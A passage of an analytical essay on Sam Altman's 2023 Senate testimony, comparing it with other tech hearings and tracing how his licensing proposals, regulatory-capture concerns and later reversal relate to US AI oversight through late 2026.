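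The chair of the committee that questioned Chew had already made up her mind. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers tells him in her opening statement, "Your platform should be banned," and predicts that he will say anything to avoid it. Blumenthal wanted to collect ideas for legislation, so he had less reason to be hostile. His subcommittee held another hearing in the series that July, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Principles for Regulation*.

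However, the amount of questioning weakens the case made by Altman's defenders. Forty-four senators with five minutes each had up to 220 minutes to question Zuckerberg, the only witness. In 2023, thirteen senators with seven minutes each had 91 minutes in the first round, divided among three witnesses. Each senator had more time to follow up than in the Zuckerberg hearing, but Altman answered questions for a much shorter time.

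More questioning did not necessarily mean better questioning. In *Six takeaways from Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony on data breaches*, Shesgreen (2018) described "mostly tough questions and often ambiguous answers". But HackerNoon (2018) quoted two Axios reporters, Kim Hart and David McCabe, who wrote that most of the 44 lawmakers were "not well versed" in how Facebook worked. They thought the senators asked mainly what Facebook could do, which let Zuckerberg stay in "a safe zone" and explain the basics. If they were right, the hearing that reporters used as a standard of toughness was tough mainly in manner. Ossoff's question about scraping was more precise than the questions they described.

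Chew's hearing is a less favorable comparison for the senators, because none of them returned to Altman's answer about equity as House members did to Chew's. Congressman Richard Hudson asked Chew whether he owned shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and Chew preferred not to say. Hours later Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, asked again, and Chew said yes. Griffith complained that members had had to "drag it out of you".

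Griffith also checked one of Chew's claims during the hearing. Chew had told members that TikTok set a 60-minute limit for teenagers, so Griffith texted his two teenage sons. The older one said he sometimes saw a notice but the app had never cut him off. Nobody tested Altman's assurances this way, though doing so would have required only some doubt about what he said, not hostility.

### The written questions

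Four senators sent Altman ten questions for the record. Kennedy, Tillis and Durbin each sent three, and Blumenthal sent one. Facebook (2018) reported receiving more than 2,000 from the Senate and House committees after Zuckerberg's two days of testimony. Some of those must have been not worth asking, but ten is few for a subject that senators had compared to the printing press and the atom bomb.

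Altman replied on 22 June, partly with boilerplate. He gave the same answer, word for word, to Kennedy, who had asked what Congress should consider when writing AI laws, and to Durbin, who had asked which regulations he supported. Blumenthal asked how AI companies should compensate the people whose work trains their models. Altman named artists who were using AI, including Paul McCartney, and mentioned a licensing deal with Shutterstock, a stock-image company, but he did not propose a way to pay people whose work OpenAI had collected from the open web.

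He gave more detail about how OpenAI decided whether to release a model, which Coons had asked about at the hearing. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models comparable to those already released. For some risks OpenAI set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse. For others it relied on judgement, including about whether its understanding of the risks had stabilized.

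Kennedy took up Altman's offer of a long list of safety tests and asked in writing for the ones OpenAI's own models had to pass before release. Altman enclosed the document OpenAI had published with GPT-4, which described the dangers its staff had looked for and what they had found. He did not supply a list of tests that a model must pass.

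## Whether the hearing helped OpenAI shape its own regulation

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, Altman told Kennedy he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also proposed safety tests that developers would have to pass before releasing a model, and audits by people who worked for neither the company nor the agency.

Marcus asked for much the same thing. He wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, in which developers would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms "in order to get that license". Licensing therefore had the support of the industry's critic on the panel as well as OpenAI. It is more natural to be suspicious of the details, such as which companies would need a licence and who would write the tests. Altman had offered to send Kennedy a list of tests and the names of people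 who could run the agency.

### How a licence could protect OpenAI

Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued that Altman's proposals would lead to regulatory capture in an opinion piece for Econlib, a free-market economics website. They wrote that OpenAI could protect its profits either by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce how many firms enter the market. They described the licences and tests Altman proposed as "hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry."

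Their argument depends on fixed costs. A licence requires lawyers, testing staff and auditors, and much of that work costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on the licence. A challenger with $100 million spends 10%, and a start-up with $10 million spends its entire revenue. The largest company still gains overall if it makes more than $10 million in profit from the customers of firms that leave the market.

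Open-source developers would have a further problem that money could not solve. Kahn had argued that they could not easily monitor or restrict use the way OpenAI can on its own servers. Marcus wanted the agency to have "authority to call things back". OpenAI could obey such an order, but a developer who had published a model for anyone to download could not, because other people would already have copies. If a licence required its holder to be able to recall a model, open-source developers could not qualify.

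But this is also a good safety reason for treating open models differently. If an open model could help someone make a new pathogen, a regulator should worry that nobody could recall the model. A rule that hurts open-source developers is evidence of regulatory capture only if it is stricter than the danger justifies.

Crombie and Nicastro also wrote that the capital needed to compete already made entry difficult and that capture would make it "virtually impossible". The high cost of entry partly weakens their case, because a company that can spend $500 million training a model could easily afford another $10 million for a licence. The added cost would matter most to developers who can build capable models cheaply, or who give them away and have little revenue to cover it.

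### Would a threshold solve the problem?

Altman answered this objection before anyone at the hearing accused him of seeking protection. When Ossoff asked him to define what a law should cover, Altman said it should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source developers and independent researchers. He said the easiest solution was to require licences only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Welch later asked about the risks of an agency, and Altman said "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders. He warned against a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle "but a smaller one couldn't".

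With the invented figures, the start-up would pay nothing under a threshold. The challenger would have to pay once it trained a model powerful enough to compete with OpenAI's. Altman's threshold would therefore protect small companies while they stayed behind, but the regulatory capture argument is mainly about companies trying to catch up.

Altman also said the computing threshold might have to come down as researchers found more efficient methods, because a dangerous model would then need less computing power. A lower threshold would bring smaller developers under the licensing rules. A capability threshold would have the same effect without a change in the law, since cheaper models would eventually be able to do what only expensive ones could before.

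The reach of a licensing threshold would depend on which capabilities Congress chose. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" people's actions or beliefs. The persuasion test might have covered models already in use. Marcus had told Hawley about research in which opinionated language models changed users' views, and Altman had called the models' ability to persuade one of his greatest concerns. Yet he told Hirono that licensing was not meant for what current models could do. Altman was answering Ossoff without preparation and had asked to follow up in writing, so his examples shouldn't be treated as a finished proposal. But they show how easily a threshold meant for a few future systems could cover many existing ones.

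A high threshold, on the other hand, would exempt some software that can cause harm. Altman conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model" and said small developers would still have to follow some rules. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let AI systems use the internet and access source code. Its developer had built it with OpenAI's tools, without having to train a powerful new model, so a threshold based on training would not cover it. Marcus wanted an outside agency to check such software for cybersecurity risks before release.

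Senators also sometimes left out Altman's exemption for small developers when they repeated his licensing idea. Graham asked whether "these tools" should need a licence. Altman began, "We think any", and Graham interrupted to say that a licence was the simplest way. Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without one. "I think it's a great analogy," Altman replied, although Welch had left out the threshold. Altman may have meant only the comparison with reactors. But he had just warned about burdens on small companies, and this was a good moment to repeat the point.

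### The warnings in the room

Marcus was the one who used the term "regulatory capture", though some coverage credits Altman with naming the danger. Altman had described unequal burdens, warning that well-meant rules could hurt small firms by accident. Speaking straight after him, Marcus said he agreed with everything Altman had said and called regulatory capture "the other obvious peril". He described a government that appeared to act while nothing really happened, except that "we just keep out the little players". Marcus thus added the concern that the rules might also fail to protect the public.

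Hawley distrusted agencies more broadly, saying industries had been capturing them for 100 years. Blumenthal warned about monopoly and also worried that agencies would lack expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientists "you guys will run circles around them". An agency without those resources might have to rely on the companies to explain their own technology, even if nobody in it was corrupt.

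The senators were friendly to Altman, but they recognized the danger that the industry could control the agency he wanted. None of them asked him how to prevent that. Hawley moved on to lawsuits, and Blumenthal, after his warning about expertise, asked Altman how OpenAI protected users' privacy. Asking who would pay the auditors, or whether the agency's staff could later work for OpenAI, would have tested the plan much better.

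### After the hearing

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, who had both treated Altman warmly, published an outline for an AI law. They proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as an example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Altman had asked for something similar, but he had told Hirono that GPT-4 did not need licensing. The senators also included provisions he had not asked for, which would let individuals sue AI companies and impose conflict-of-interest rules on the new body's staff, partly to prevent capture. Congress never passed the plan.

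OpenAI was meanwhile trying to influence the European Union's AI Act, which was much closer to passing. TIME reported in June 2023, using European Commission documents, that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the act. In 2022 OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category with strict legal duties. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Marcus later cited the lobbying and the threat as reasons to doubt Altman's testimony.

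Altman's positions were strictly consistent. A person can support licences for powerful future models and still think the EU's high-risk category is unsuitable for current ones, which is roughly what he told Hirono. But supporting a licence that no legislature had yet drafted placed no duties on OpenAI, while the European rules would soon have imposed real ones. Blumenthal had complained about similar behaviour in his closing remarks, and had thought Altman might be different.

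### The reversal in 2025

Altman returned to Congress on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

Cruz's question was loaded, but Altman could have rejected heavy-handed rules while defending a lighter licence, and he did not. His 2023 plan was itself a form of prior approval, since it would have required developers to pass the agency's tests before releasing a model. He also told Cruz he was nervous about setting standards too early. When Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman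 said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman did not oppose all regulation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the industry could regulate itself for now, and Altman said no. When Klobuchar described a bill about the riskiest applications of AI, he told her that a risk-based approach made "a lot of sense". That approach is close to the precision regulation Montgomery had defended in 2023.

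Altman came closest to explaining his change in his answer to Schatz. He said it was easy for policy to go too far and that "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of the consequences. He did not say what he had learned, and Schatz did not ask. He argued to Cruz that if rules prevented American companies from building the best products, people would use someone else's. He had made a similar point in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American industry and let China move faster, but at that time he thought the risk was worth taking.

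Opinion on Capitol Hill had also "shifted dramatically in favor of scant, if any, regulation", according to Axios. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, Goldman (2025) reported that Altman faced few hostile questions and said little about AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. Senators welcomed him both when he asked for licences in 2023 and when he opposed prior approval in 2025, and each time he largely agreed with the senators running the hearing.

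Marcus wrote that Altman was "phenomenal at reading the room" and that he probably should not have believed Altman in 2023. Marcus had particular reason to feel misled, because Altman had endorsed his idea of international AI governance in front of the senators. But he exaggerated when he wrote that Altman was now trying to block regulation "at every turn", since Altman had accepted some rules in his answers to Schatz and Klobuchar. Altman may have been insincere in 2023, or he may have changed his mind over the next two years, but in either case his earlier support had not committed him to anything.

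### Licensing in December 2026

No US law requires a federal licence to develop or release an AI model, so OpenAI cannot have captured a licensing agency or used licences to keep competitors out of the market. Companies can also benefit by delaying or weakening rules, and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe and Altman's 2025 testimony are evidence that the company tried to do this. It is harder to show that this made a difference in the United States, because Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law and Cruz opposed prior approval before Altman spoke. The warmth of the 2023 hearing does not explain the lack of rules either, since the senators liked Altman largely because he was asking for regulation.

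The government has instead adopted voluntary versions of the pre-release checks and outside audits in Altman's plan. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a review process for advanced models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies could give national security agencies early access, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a release.

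The way officials developed this process is closer to what critics feared in 2023 than anything that followed directly from the hearing. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on a draft, and that Altman planned to meet the Treasury and Commerce secretaries days before the deadline to finish it. The White House completed the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public.

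Large companies had a say in the process, and most of their smaller competitors could not read the result. But a voluntary review does not legally keep anyone out of the market, as a licensing requirement could. This influence is also hard to trace to a friendly Senate hearing three years earlier, under a different president. Anthropic and Google, which did not testify at the hearing, had the same opportunity to comment as OpenAI.

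The audits are voluntary too. Six companies, including OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In 2023 Altman wanted auditors to check models against standards that the government would enforce by taking away licences, but the new audits have no such power behind them.

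Some members of Congress want to make the system compulsory. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026).

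*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, is closest to Altman's 2023 plan. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the model's safety. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that companies may find the voluntary reviews hard to refuse.

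Hawley and Marcus had worried about control by industry, but a regulator in the Commerce Department can also lose its independence to the president's staff. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company with good access to the White House might also benefit from that arrangement.

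OpenAI has moved back towards supporting legislation, at least in general terms. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters in July that the company still believed in "some kind of national standard" passed by Congress. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Neither statement amounts to support for licences. Schiff's bill would give Altman a chance to say whether he still wants the agency he described to Kennedy, but the bill has no Republican sponsor so far.
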